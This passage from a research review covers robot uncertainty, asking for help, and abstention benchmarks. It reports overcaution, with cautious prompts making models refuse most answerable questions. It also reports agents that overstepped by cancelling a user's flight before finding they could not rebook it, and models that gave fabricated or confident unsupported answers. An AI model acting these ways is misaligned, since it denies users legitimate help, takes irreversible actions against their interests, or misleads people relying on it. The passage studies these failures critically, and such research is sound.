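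*CoFineLLM* (2025) instead trains the language model further so that a single option passes the cut-off more often. It applies conformal prediction as before and reports substantially lower help rates. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, lists other extensions, including one that separates ambiguous instructions from difficult ones. Explore until Confident, the subject of the next section, uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot has seen enough to stop exploring.

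Asking fewer questions is an improvement only if the robot drops the unnecessary ones. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions, one clear and one ambiguous in each pair. A robot should ask which of two mugs somebody wants, because tastes vary, but it should not ask whether to wash the vegetables for a salad. KnowNo and two other conformal methods struggled with the test. Ivanova and colleagues conclude that a model's token probabilities are probably a poor measure of its uncertainty. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models, all far behind current ones, so the scores are weak evidence of how a planner built on a 2026 model would do.

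### Acting, asking or learning

KnowNo assumes that the robot can do whatever the person chooses. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops this assumption. Its method, Uncertainty-Aware Policy Steering, draws ten possible movements from the network that controls the arm. A second network predicts what each movement would lead to, and a vision-language model (one that takes images and text and produces text) describes each predicted result. The vision-language model then scores the descriptions, along with the option "none of the above", against the instruction.

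Yuan and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that has to put a block into a hole. None of its sampled movements reaches the front left hole. With a cut-off of 0.25, their example scores would lead to these responses:

| Instruction | Misses the holes | Back left | Back right | None of the above | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Back left corner" | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.05 | Act |
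| "My dominant-hand side" | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.15 | Ask which side |
| "Front left hole" | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.87 | Ask a person to take over, and learn from it |

In the last case, the robot lacks the skill, so asking which hole the person means would not help. Instead, the person guides the arm, and the robot uses the recording to train a small network that corrects its movements.

Yuan and colleagues found that vision-language models were too confident when they scored the options directly. If all ten movements put the block in the right-hand hole, the model scored that option highly without accounting for the possibility that the person was left-handed. They instead have the model first list the person's possible intentions, with a probability for each, and then score the options under each intention. If left and right are equally likely but every movement uses the right-hand hole,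 "none of the above" gets about half the total score, so the robot no longer acts on a guess.

On a task of placing a cup in one of two bins, an earlier method without calibration raised the success rate by 45 percentage points when instructions were clear, but by only 15 when they were ambiguous. Clarifying questions added another 15 points in the ambiguous cases. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so 15 points is three trials. People took over for about 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when they watched and intervened as they saw fit. But Yuan and colleagues counted each question as one step of human control, so the reduction would be smaller if answering a question were more of a burden than controlling the robot for one step.

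### When errors have different costs

KnowNo limits how often the robot is wrong but ignores how much each error matters. Suppose somebody asks for a mug and later for some tablets. Each time, the planner has two candidates, with scores of 0.80 and 0.20, and the cut-off is 0.25, so KnowNo acts without asking. Assume that the scores are true probabilities and that asking carries a penalty of 1 point. If the penalty for the wrong mug is 2 points, guessing has an expected penalty of 0.4 and the robot is right not to ask. If the penalty for the wrong tablets is 100 points, the expected penalty is 20 and the robot should ask.

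KnowNo can also ask when any of the remaining options would be acceptable. If a person wants a soda and doesn't mind which, both the Coke and the Sprite may pass the cut-off. Ren and colleagues adapt the calibration to tasks with several acceptable answers, but the robot still asks whenever more than one option remains.

A designer could set a stricter error allowance for tablets than for mugs. But each allowance needs its own calibration cases, and an allowance of 0.1% needs at least 999 of them before the method can exclude any option.

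The value-of-information method of Dong and colleagues takes the stakes into account. In one example, they compare it with an agent that stops asking questions at 90% confidence. In a medical diagnosis worth 10 points, the confidence-based agent would have stopped after nine questions with the wrong disease. At that point, the value-based agent estimated that another question was worth 0.70 points, more than the 0.05-point penalty for asking, so it continued and reached a different diagnosis. In an animal-guessing task worth 1 point, the value-based agent stopped after eight questions at 55% confidence. The confidence-based agent continued to the 17th question and gave the same answer, an alpaca.

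*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar rule. Its agent samples several questions and several actions, then compares the best question with the best action. People may weigh questions similarly. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that they ask when their best available action risks a large loss compared with what they could achieve if they knew everything.

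These methods give up KnowNo's main advantage, a guarantee that holds even if the confidence scores are wrong. In Dong and colleagues' tests, the models' probabilities were reasonably calibrated for animals but less so for diseases. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method also did poorly when the penalty for asking questions was high. At a penalty of 0.20 points per question, the best policy was to ask nothing and score 0, but the value-based agent scored −0.96.

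### Putting a price on each question

Some questions ask for much more help than others. A robot looking for a particular laptop might ask whether the one in front of it is right, or ask for directions to it. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask When It Pays*, charge for each type of question in a simulated search for objects:

| Question | Price |
|---|---|
| Is this the right object? | 0.103 |
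| Which room or area is it in? | 0.162 |
| What does it look like? | 0.182 |
| Which way should I go? | 0.240 |

A successful search scores e to the power of minus the total penalty for the robot's questions, and a failed search scores 0. A robot that succeeds after one question about the room and one about the object scores 0.77. If it asks for directions eight times, it scores 0.15.

Robots asked many unnecessary questions when there was no penalty for asking. Without a penalty, a navigation agent called GTA asked 8.3 questions per search and stopped within 1.5 m of the target 26.7% of the time. With a penalty for asking, it asked 3.4 questions per search, and its success rate hardly changed, at 26.0%. Its weighted score rose from 6.4 to 15.9 out of 100.

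Zhao and colleagues' own agent, using the small model Qwen3.5-8B, reached the target in 35.3% of searches with questions and 20.0% without. Penalties for asking questions reduced the first figure to a weighted score of 21.4. They list a weighted score of 14.2 for the version that asks nothing, but by their formula it should score 20.0 because it incurs no penalties. Asking would then add only 1.4 points after penalties. With GPT-5.4, the agent reached the target in 41.6% of searches and had a weighted score of 25.0.

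The penalties reflect how informative each type of answer is, based on a language model's ratings of directions that people had written. They help judge how much of the search a robot did by itself, but they don't measure the effort of answering, since a person may find it as easy to say "in the kitchen" as "yes". A household robot that used these penalties might avoid the most helpful question even when it took no longer to answer.

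### Which missing facts change the plan

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models ask the questions whose answers could change a decision. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as delivery routes and staff rotas. A simulated operator knows facts missing from the records, for example that a truck has broken down or a road is closed.

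For each missing fact, a solver computes a regret:

regret = min over plans x of max(loss of x if the fact is false, loss of x if it is true)

The loss is 0 for the best possible plan and 1 for a plan that nobody can carry out. If one plan is best whether or not the fact is true, the regret is 0 and the planner does not need to ask. The measure uses the worst case instead of probabilities, so it needs no calibrated belief, but it gives an unlikely fact the same weight as a likely one.

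In one task, a planner chooses a blend of ingredients for sweets. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the best profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so the regret is 0. The true price of maltose does change the best blend, and the regret is 0.093. A planner that asked about whichever price affected profit most might ask about the wrong ingredient.

Regret also depends on what else the planner knows. In a task about shared rides, a 25-minute limit on each ride has a regret of 0 for a planner that knows only the records, but 0.141 for one that knows all the other missing facts. A planner that judges the value of each question separately could therefore overlook the limit. A robot that considers sensor readings one at a time can make the same kind of mistake.

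Tang and colleagues paired many of the facts that mattered with similar-sounding ones that did not. The early return of one vehicle might change the best plan, for instance, while the early return of another did not. They ran each model once on every task in 2026:

| Model | First plans that would not work | Average loss when it had to ask | Average loss with all facts given | Useful facts learned | Similar useless facts learned |
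|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

GPT-6.1 Sol could plan almost perfectly when it had the facts, so most of its shortfall came from facts it failed to find out. Asking more questions did not solve this. On 17 larger tasks, it asked roughly 11 questions per task but learned 37% of the useful facts and 39% of the useless ones. These were office tasks without a robot, but they suggest a planner can use facts well and still be poor at recognising which ones it lacks.

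### When the person may not know

KnowNo was designed mainly for ambiguous instructions. A person usually knows which bowl they meant, but may be wrong about whether the cup is still in the cabinet. Suppose KnowNo keeps the right option 90% of the time and asks in 60% of cases, and the person answers one question in ten incorrectly. The success rate could then fall to 84%, and the guarantee does not account for this drop.

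People may also leave out information the robot needs. Tang and colleagues had 19 participants play the operator in 79 sessions. After the planner proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the participants' replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. An ordinary language model in the same role left it out 7% of the time, so tests with simulated people can make asking look more useful than it is.

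In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), a robot explores with a remote operator available to help. The paper models this as a POMDP whose hidden state includes the operator's expertise and whether help would speed up the task. The robot should continue alone if help is unlikely to improve matters.

A robot can also check the answer. In *Knowing When to Yield*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) studied household agents in ALFWorld whose simulated user sometimes gave the wrong location for an object. Their agent can accept the claim, reject it, ask again or go and look. In one example, the user says the saltshaker is in cabinet 2, and the agent gives this a 50% chance of being true. The penalty for a wrong decision is 1 point, so accepting and rejecting both have an expected penalty of 0.5. The penalty is 0.25 for asking again and 0.10 for looking, so the agent opens the cabinet.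 It finds a glass bottle and a plate, and rejects the claim. If it had given the claim a 95% chance, accepting would have had an expected penalty of 0.05, and it should have accepted the claim without looking.

Cheng and colleagues also set the starting probability from how often each kind of object had appeared in each place in the training households. In 340 new scenarios, this reduced the agent's penalty for checking and asking, and the agent judged 98.8% of the claims correctly. It is less clear how much the option to look contributed. In another 308 scenarios, they compared the agent with one that used the same probabilities but did not weigh the value of looking, and the difference in penalty was too uncertain to show which agent was better. ALFWorld also lists everything in an opened cabinet without error, so one look always shows whether an object is there, whereas a real robot might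 miss a saltshaker behind a plate.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person's attention, a difficulty Waymo's fleet had on a larger scale. An agent that searches for a missing fact itself leaves the person free for other requests, but it uses its own time, and each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed. If it asks, it can work on something else until the answer arrives.

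## Explore until Confident: a robot that decides when it has seen enough to answer

KnowNo gets missing information from a person. *Explore until Confident* (Ren, Clark and colleagues, 2024) adapts KnowNo's calibration for a robot that has to find the answer itself, a task called embodied question answering. For example, someone asks the robot to check whether the stove is off. The robot starts at a random place in a home for which it has no map. After each view, it must decide whether it has seen enough to answer and, if not, where to look next. Newer systems score higher, but several of them use uncalibrated confidence to decide when to stop.

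### Choosing where to look

The robot uses a depth camera to map free, occupied and unexplored space, and finds the frontiers. A vision-language model then estimates which directions are likely to lead to the answer. The model has no memory of earlier views, so the software stores its estimates on the map. At each stop:

1. The software marks three points on the visible floor and labels them A, B and C in the image.
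2. It asks the model which direction to explore for this question. The probabilities of the three letters are the local scores.
3. It asks whether any direction in the image is worth exploring. The probability of "yes" is the global score.
4. It combines the two scores and writes the result onto the map around each point.
5. The robot picks a frontier at random, with better odds for those that have high scores at the frontier or just beyond it. It drives up to 3 m and takes another picture.

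The local scores only compare directions within one image, so the most promising corner of a bathroom could score as highly as the door to the kitchen. The global score corrects for this by lowering the score of every direction in an unpromising view.

### Deciding when to stop

The robot answers multiple-choice questions. At each step t, the model gives a probability pₜ(y) for each answer y. The software also asks the model whether it is confident about answering from the current view, and uses the probability of "yes" as a relevance score, rₜ. Each answer then receives a penalty:

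penalty(y, t) = rₜ · (1 − pₜ(y))

The robot discards an answer once that answer's penalty exceeds a cut-off, and stops exploring when only one answer is left. An irrelevant view has a relevance near 0, so it cannot eliminate any answer, however high the model's confidence is.

In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, the question is whether the dishwasher in the kitchen is open, and the robot stops at step 16, when it sees the open dishwasher. The scores and the two earlier views in this table are invented, with a cut-off of 0.5:

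| Step | View | Relevance | Probability of yes / no | Penalty for yes / no | Answers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blank wall | 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.05 / 0.01 | Both |
| 9 | Living room, with a doorway to the kitchen | 0.20 | 0.40 / 0.60 | 0.12 / 0.08 | Both |
| 16 | Open dishwasher | 0.80 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.08 / 0.72 | Yes |

A rule based only on the answer probabilities would have made the robot stop at the blank wall and answer "no". Ren and colleagues found that the model often gave confident, biased answers when shown views like this.

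### Why the calibration covers whole searches

KnowNo calibrates on whole tasks because errors add up over several steps. A search can have dozens of steps that depend on each other. Two pictures taken a metre apart may show the same misleading oven, and what the robot saw earlier determines where it goes next. The error rate on single images is therefore a poor guide to the error rate on whole searches. Suppose a cut-off keeps the right answer in 99% of single images, and each search has 40 images. It could keep the right answer throughout anywhere from 60% of searches, if no search contains more than one error, to 99%, if all the errors fall in the same 1% of searches.

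Ren and colleagues therefore count each search as one calibration example. The robot explores up to its step limit, and the software records the largest penalty that the right answer received at any step. The researchers set the cut-off from 300 of these penalties, as in KnowNo. If the largest penalty in a new search is within the cut-off, so are all the others, and the right answer is kept throughout the search. The views within a search can depend on each other in any way, as long as the new search comes from the same mix of homes and questions as the old ones. The robot must also explore in the same way, because a different planner or model would produce different views and scores.

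*ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) measured what goes wrong without this step in agents that follow route instructions through buildings. The agents were first calibrated on single steps pooled from many routes. Most steps were easy, so the cut-off became very strict. At an error allowance of 30%, two of the four agents kept only their top choice at many settings, and the correct action dropped out more often than the allowance permitted. When calibration instead used the worst score from each route, the share of routes that kept the correct action throughout was within 0.2 percentage points of the target. That share fell below the target when the test buildings were new.

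Calibrating single judgments can still be useful when an error only causes a detour. *CovNav* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) asks a small language model, Qwen3-8B, whether the object a robot is looking for is likely to be near one it has just seen, such as a bed near a sofa. If the calibrated set doesn't contain exactly one answer, the model reasons at length before answering again, which happened for 12.4% of queries. On 100 searches in one set of scanned homes, the robot's success rate was 62.8%, compared with 51.5% when the model never reasoned at length and 64.2% when it always did. The calibration limits errors about pairs of objects but gives no guarantee about the search as a whole.

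### What each part contributed

Ren and colleagues built a dataset called HM-EQA, with 500 questions about 267 scanned indoor scenes. GPT-4V wrote the questions from sample views, and the researchers removed those that were too easy or that mentioned objects nobody could see. The questions cover where an object is, what it looks like, how many there are, whether it is present, and what state it is in. The step limit is three times the square root of the floor area in square metres, so a 400 m² home has a limit of 60 steps.

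"Explore until Confident" first tested exploration alone by giving every robot a fixed number of steps. Using all of its steps and the open model Prismatic, the paper's robot answered 58.4% of the questions correctly. It reached the same success rate in fewer steps than a robot that chose frontiers without a model, or one that used CLIP, a simpler program that matches images to text. The gap became clear after about 20% to 30% of the steps. Removing either the local or the global score made the robot no better than plain frontier exploration. The version without the global score started faster but got stuck in unhelpful places.

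The robot's main weakness was interpreting images. Most wrong answers came after it had seen the relevant object. Replacing Prismatic with GPT-4V raised success to 73.9%, and training Prismatic on 300 of the questions raised its success on the other 200 from 56.2% to 68.1%.

Explore until Confident calibrated its stopping rule on 300 questions and tested it on 200. The calibrated robot used 71% of its step limit to answer 58% of the questions correctly, while a robot that stopped at a fixed relevance score used 85%. In the 400 m² home, that is about 43 steps instead of 51. The raw relevance score was hard to use by itself because its highest value was below 0.5 in most searches that ended in a right answer.

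Explore until Confident also reports six questions tried on a real Fetch robot, with thresholds chosen for a success rate of about 50%. The calibrated rule and the relevance rule each got four right, and the calibrated rule took fewer steps on two of the questions. Both failures happened because the model misread a useful view. In one, the robot saw elevators with a "2" on a sign and still gave the wrong floor. Six trials are too few to compare the rules, but the failures match those in simulation.

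### A confident mistake ends the search

Suppose the robot had seen a closed oven at step 9 and the model had mistaken it for the dishwasher. With a relevance of 0.7 and a probability of 0.9 for "no", the penalty for "yes" would be 0.63. The robot would discard the right answer and stop, seven steps before it reached the dishwasher. Even if several answers remained, a later, better view would not help, because the robot could not restore an answer it had discarded.

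As with KnowNo, the error allowance is an average over all searches, so errors can be more common among those that end with a confident answer. With a 10% allowance, the robot may rule out the right answer in 10 searches out of 100. If only 50 of the 100 end with a single answer, all 10 errors could be among those 50, and one in five confident answers would be wrong.

A more capable model may not solve the problem. In *GraphEQA*, Saxena, Buchanan and colleagues (2024) reran Explore until Confident on HM-EQA with several models and compared it with their own system, which gives the model a structured list of the rooms and objects seen so far. GraphEQA stops when the model states that it is confident or reports a confidence above 0.9, and neither signal is calibrated.

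| System and model | Correct with high confidence | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Explore until Confident, Prismatic | 51.7% | 18.7 |
| Explore until Confident, GPT-4o | 46.4% | 3.4 |
| Explore until Confident, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.3% | 6.4 |
| GraphEQA, GPT-4o | 63.5% | 5.1 |
| GraphEQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.0% | 2.9 |

The first row counts steps differently because that robot always used all its allowed steps, then answered from the step where it was most confident. Saxena and colleagues attribute the low score with GPT-4o to overconfidence, which ended searches before the robot had explored enough. Many of GPT-4o's correct answers were also common-sense guesses, unsupported by anything the robot had seen. GraphEQA's higher scores suggest that a better record of what the robot has seen can matter more than calibrating when it stops, although no test in this comparison combined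 the two.

Later models also stopped too early. *ESI-Bench* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 on questions that require an agent to move around or handle objects. GPT-5 was 64.2% accurate at judging whether objects were touching when it chose its own views, and 90.0% accurate when given the views from a good route. People who chose their own views reached 88.3%. The people looked for angles that might prove them wrong, whereas the models tended to keep moving in one direction and grow more confident. In one case, a model choosing between a cupboard and a piano guessed "cupboard", backed away to the left, saw nothing that tested the guess, and gave the wrong answer with more confidence.

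### A question with no answer uses the whole budget

If the black suitcase is in the car, no view of the house will show it. The relevance score should stay low, so the robot won't rule out any answers and will search until it reaches its limit, which is 60 steps in the 400 m² home. It then guesses, giving the owner the most probable answer from the view with the highest relevance.

The robot has no option to report that it did not find the suitcase. Ren and colleagues suggest letting the model propose its own answers and adding KnowNo's "an option not listed here", but that option is meant for cases where the model fails to propose the right answer. The calibration wouldn't help either, because every question in the calibration set has an answer in the building.

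The rule also doesn't factor in whether another look is worth the effort. After the robot has searched the bedrooms, hallway and storage room, the chance that the next view will show the suitcase is probably small, but the rule doesn't use that chance to decide when to stop. Like KnowNo, it leaves out how serious a wrong answer would be.

Several later systems also answer when their time is up. The one in *Memory-Centric Embodied Question Answering* (2025) answers when it reaches either a plain confidence threshold or the step limit. Before moving, the model in *EviSeek* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lists what it needs to observe. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, this raised accuracy on ESI-Bench questions to 59.3%, from 55.7% for an agent that stopped at a self-reported confidence of 0.80. But EviSeek can close an item on the list without finding any evidence for it, and it answers once every item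 is closed or the budget runs out.

### CPNav calibrates the directions

A calibrated stopping rule does not prevent a robot from searching in the wrong places. In *Prune-Then-Plan*, Frahm, Patel and colleagues (2025) found that overconfident models made robots go back and forth between frontiers. They used the model only to reject frontiers with scores similar to those of frontiers that people had labelled as bad, then sent the robot to the nearest remaining one. This raised the answer score on one benchmark from 29.2 to 34.3 out of 100, but the method has no formal error guarantee.

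*CPNav* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) offers such a guarantee for a robot that searches an unfamiliar home for an object, such as a bed. Anushri Dixit worked on it, as well as on KnowNo and Explore until Confident. At each step, the software proposes short moves that avoid obstacles and lead to unexplored space. GPT-5 Nano scores how promising the view is and how promising each move is, and the software multiplies the view's score by each move's score. The robot discards moves that fall below a cut-off and takes the highest-scoring move that remains. If no moves remain, it backtracks to an earlier place with an untried move.

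Explore until Confident set its cut-off using 500 simulated searches. The cut-off blocks a route if any move on it scores too low, so in each search the software compared the routes to the object and looked for the one whose lowest score was highest. Suppose one route has scores of 0.50, 0.04 and 0.60, and another has 0.30, 0.20 and 0.25. The second is better because its lowest score is 0.20, compared with 0.04 for the first. The final cut-off in simulation was 0.06, which would block only the first route.

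With an error allowance of 30%, the robot keeps every move on such a route in at least 70% of new searches. Chen and colleagues prove that it reaches the object in those searches if the proposed moves include a route to it and the robot carries out its moves reliably, backtracks through everything it has kept, and has enough steps.

Under those same conditions, a robot that discarded nothing would reach the object every time. So the guarantee limits the harm from discarding moves, and any benefit has to come from saving steps. The results fit this. With a limit of 50 steps, CPNav succeeded in 73.0% of searches, compared with 60.3% for a robot that always followed the highest score. With a limit of 200 steps, the gap shrank from about 13 points to 5.

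Chen and colleagues ran 200 searches in each of two sets of scanned buildings, HM3D and MP3D, and included two other recent systems, STRIVE and WMNav:

| Method | HM3D: success | HM3D: distance | MP3D: success | MP3D: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPNav | 86.0% | 29.2 m | 77.0% | 32.1 m |
| Highest score, no calibration | 81.0% | 35.4 m | 68.5% | 36.4 m |
| STRIVE | 82.5% | 17.6 m | 71.5% | 21.0 m |
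| WMNav | 80.0% | 18.2 m | 75.0% | 18.5 m |

CPNav found the object most often, but it backtracked and so traveled much farther than STRIVE and WMNav. Its lead over WMNav on MP3D was only four successful searches. In two real apartments, it succeeded in 20 of 24 trials, compared with 16 of 24 without calibration. The researchers had calibrated that robot in simulation with an allowance of 45%, so its guarantee was only 55% and held only if the apartments resembled the simulated homes.

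### What CPNav leaves uncalibrated

CPNav can recover from a wrong turn, but not from ending its search by mistake. It uses a separate GPT-5 Nano query to check whether the object is in view, and ends the search if the answer is yes, even if the model has mistaken a sofa for a bed. Chen and colleagues do not calibrate this judgment, and their proof covers reaching the object but not recognising it.

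This kind of error is common in object search. *Decide Before You Move* (2026) breaks down 600 searches by a different system, 422 of which succeeded. In 72 of the 178 failures, or about 40%, the robot stopped at something it had mistaken for the target. A calibrated choice of direction would not have prevented those errors.

CPNav also cannot reliably establish that an object is absent. It stops when it has no untried moves left or reaches its step limit. If it stops without finding a bed, it may have discarded the move that led to one. The guarantee does not cover homes without a bed, because there is no route to find. The usual scoring gives researchers little reason to work on this problem. In *F2A-ObjectNav* (2026), for example, a search ends when the robot accepts an object or runs out of steps, and both running out of steps and accepting the wrong object count as failures.

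## Tests of whether robots decline questions and orders they lack the evidence for

In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that robots need to abstain, meaning to decline when they lack the evidence. In their example, an elderly person asks a household robot whether the bathroom floor is wet. The robot has never been in the bathroom but answers that the floor is dry, so the person could slip.

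Half of the questions in AbstainEQA, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, have no answer the robot could support, unlike the questions used to test Explore until Confident. Other researchers have since tested whether robots decline unsuitable orders and whether they are truthful when they report that a job is done. Most models did badly, but even a high score on some of these tests means little, because a model can refuse without understanding anything.

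Wu and colleagues first estimated how often people ask questions that a robot lacks the evidence to answer. They showed 50 people videos of indoor scenes, filmed from a robot's point of view, and each person wrote ten questions. Two annotators tried to answer every question from the video, and a third settled disagreements. The annotators judged that a robot should decline to answer 162 of the 500 questions, or 32.4%. This is only a rough estimate, because people who have just watched a short clip may not ask what they would ask a robot at home.

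### Which gaps the models noticed

Annotators wrote 1,636 questions that a model should decline to answer, divided into five categories. Wu and colleagues paired them with 1,636 answerable questions from OpenEQA, an older benchmark. In most of the tests, the model received images from an earlier walk through the building and could not collect more.

GPT-4o judged the replies and counted one as an abstention only if it gave no concrete answer, so "most likely red" counted as answering. On a sample that people had also labelled, GPT-4o was right 92% of the time but missed 15% of the abstentions, so the models' scores may be slightly too low.

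The scores below are abstention recall, the share of questions needing abstention on which the model abstained:

| Category | Example | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | "Who put the vase on the table?" | 86.3% | 73.5% | 51.9% | 99.1% |
| Needs physical action | What is inside a closed box? | 60.9% | 55.2% | 25.1% | 98.7% |
| False premise | What is the teddy bear made of? (There is no teddy bear.) | 39.7% | 10.9% | 13.2% | 94.2% |
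| Personal preference | Is the painting beautiful? | 15.1% | 10.9% | 13.4% | 75.2% |
| Ambiguous reference | "What is on the white cabinet?" (There are several.) | 4.4% | 5.9% | 3.7% | 88.6% |
| All | | 42.8% | 32.1% | 22.2% | 91.2% |

Of the six models, all from 2025 or earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the worst, at 1.0%.

The overall scores understate how often some models recognise that they have not observed a relevant fact. Only the first two rows are mainly about such facts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged about 74% on them. Five of the six models scored worst on ambiguous reference, where the robot may have seen every cabinet and still not know which one the person means. KnowNo addresses that problem by asking the user.

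On the other hand, the 86.3% may overstate how well Gemini would handle "Is the bathroom floor wet?" A model can often tell from the wording that "Who put the vase on the table?" is unanswerable, because pictures of a room rarely show who did something earlier. Many robots could answer the bathroom question, so to decline it, the model has to notice that none of its images show the bathroom.

### What a cautious prompt costs

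The simplest remedy is to tell the model that it may abstain. When Wu and colleagues added a short prompt saying this to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, its recall (the share of questions requiring abstention on which it abstained) rose from 28.6% to 75.9%. Its precision (the share of its abstentions that were needed) fell from 76.9% to 56.8%. The benchmark has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, so these figures imply that the model went from refusing about 9% of the answerable questions to refusing 58%. The share of questions on which it chose correctly between answering and abstaining hardly changed, from 60% to 59%.

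If 32.4% of questions need abstention, as in the survey, then over 1,000 questions the prompt would prevent about 153 unsupported answers and cause about 331 needless refusals. It therefore helps only if an unsupported answer is more than about twice as bad as a needless refusal. That is probably true for questions about whether a floor is wet but not for questions about the colour of a sofa, and the prompt makes the model more cautious about both.

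In a smaller test where the robot could move around, Wu and colleagues gave the Explore until Confident system a longer prompt that listed the five categories with rules for each. Recall reached 99.5%, but precision fell to 49.9%, the precision a robot would get by refusing every question.

Researchers often combine recall and precision into one number, the F1 score, which can hide how often a model abstains unnecessarily. If half the questions in a test require abstention, a model that always abstains has an F1 of 0.67. *Semantic Flip* (2026) reports the same score for a much larger Qwen model with a short cautious prompt, on 380 of the AbstainEQA questions. That model abstained on 89% of the questions that required it, but also refused 76% of the answerable ones.

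### Longer reasoning and extra training

Reasoning at length before answering did not help either. It lowered the recall of Qwen3-VL-32B from 31.3% to 21.7% and raised its precision from 87.5% to 91.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's recall fell by one point. *Semantic Flip* reports a more extreme case. With a detailed cautious prompt, the large Qwen model abstained on 95% of the questions that needed it and answered only 13% of the others. Adding "let us think step by step" made it abstain on only 20% of the first kind and answer 93% of the second. The model now answered most questions of both kinds and was only slightly better at telling them apart.

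Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on examples of both kinds. The results looked excellent until they changed or removed the images:

| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 26.9% | 77.7% |
| Trained with the right images | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| Trained with random images | 83.3% | 87.9% |
| Trained on text only | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| A simple program that counts words | 85.1% | 86.5% |

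The model had learned which wordings usually called for abstention. For example, it gave the same reply to "What shape is the mirror?" whether the room had one mirror or several. A text-only program can score twice as high as Gemini 2.5 Pro on AbstainEQA, so a high score does not establish that a model checks its evidence. Wu and colleagues suggest asking identical questions about different scenes, so that the wording no longer predicts whether abstaining is correct.

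*Semantic Flip* applies a similar idea to training. Its software takes an answerable question about a video and erases the object in question from every frame, so that the right response is to abstain. It also makes examples by keeping the video and rewriting the question. The researchers used both kinds to train a small add-on that decides whether a 7B model should answer. On the 380 questions, the model abstained on 82% of those it should have declined but answered only 52% of the rest. That is still a better balance than the prompts achieved.

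### Orders a robot should not carry out

Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, tested orders instead of questions. Their benchmark, RoboAbstention, gives a vision-language model an instruction and one picture from a robot dataset, and the model replies with what it would do. The benchmark contains 6,069 instructions for 1,250 pictures.

The benchmark's instructions were generated in three steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the objects in each picture, with their states and positions, and named some absent objects. Software then used fixed rules to search the list for problems, such as two bowls of the same colour. Finally, the software put the objects into sentence templates, such as "pick up the red bowl". The rules always apply the same definitions, but if Claude overlooked an object, the benchmark may treat a reasonable order as a bad one.

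The categories resemble those in AbstainEQA, with additions for physical tasks, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup or handing over a block without touching it. These are some of the abstention rates:

| Model | All instructions | Object not in the picture | Several matching objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.0% | 75.2% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.4% | 59.4% | 2.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.8% | 47.7% | 3.8% |
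| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 16.5% | 31.7% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.9% | 10.4% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 9.2% | 23.2% | 1.4% |

Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 is designed for planning robot actions, yet it abstained less than half as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. As in AbstainEQA, the models detected a missing object far more often than an ambiguous one. GPT-5.4 never abstained in the 420 cases with several matching objects. Yeke and colleagues sorted GPT-5.4's failures and found that in the largest group, 964 cases, it picked one plausible target. In another 430, it made up an object or target that the picture did not support.

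More reasoning again reduced abstention. GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on 14.2% of instructions without reasoning and 9.8% at the highest reasoning setting. Yeke and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning may lead a model to construct a workaround instead of recognising that it should stop.

The standard prompt probably lowered all these scores. It told the model to respond as a robot trying to complete the task and did not mention declining. On a subset of 1,000 instructions, a prompt that allowed abstention and listed reasons for it raised Gemini Robotics ER 1.6's score from 18.2% to 90.8% and GPT-5.4 Mini's from 15.4% to 88.3%. Adding worked examples raised the scores to 93.6% and 88.6%. So the models could decline most of these orders when the prompt gave them that option.

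The new prompts that produced these gains may also have made the models refuse reasonable orders, but Yeke and colleagues did not measure this. Every instruction in RoboAbstention calls for abstention, so a robot that refused everything would score 100%. In AbstainEQA, where half the questions were answerable, a cautious prompt led to many needless refusals.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests software agents, which book travel or manage files, on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, such as a missing piece of information or a broken tool. The agent should complete one task and abstain on the other, and it scores only if it gets both right. Always acting and always refusing therefore both score 0, and choosing at random scores at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 models scored below 50%.

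Liu and colleagues also check what the agent did before it declined. In one case, a user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook on the next departure. Some agents cancelled first, found no suitable seat, and then told the user the rebooking had failed. A robot that has thrown something away gains little by asking whether it picked the right object, so a test for robots should examine their actions as well as their replies.

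### Reports that the job is done

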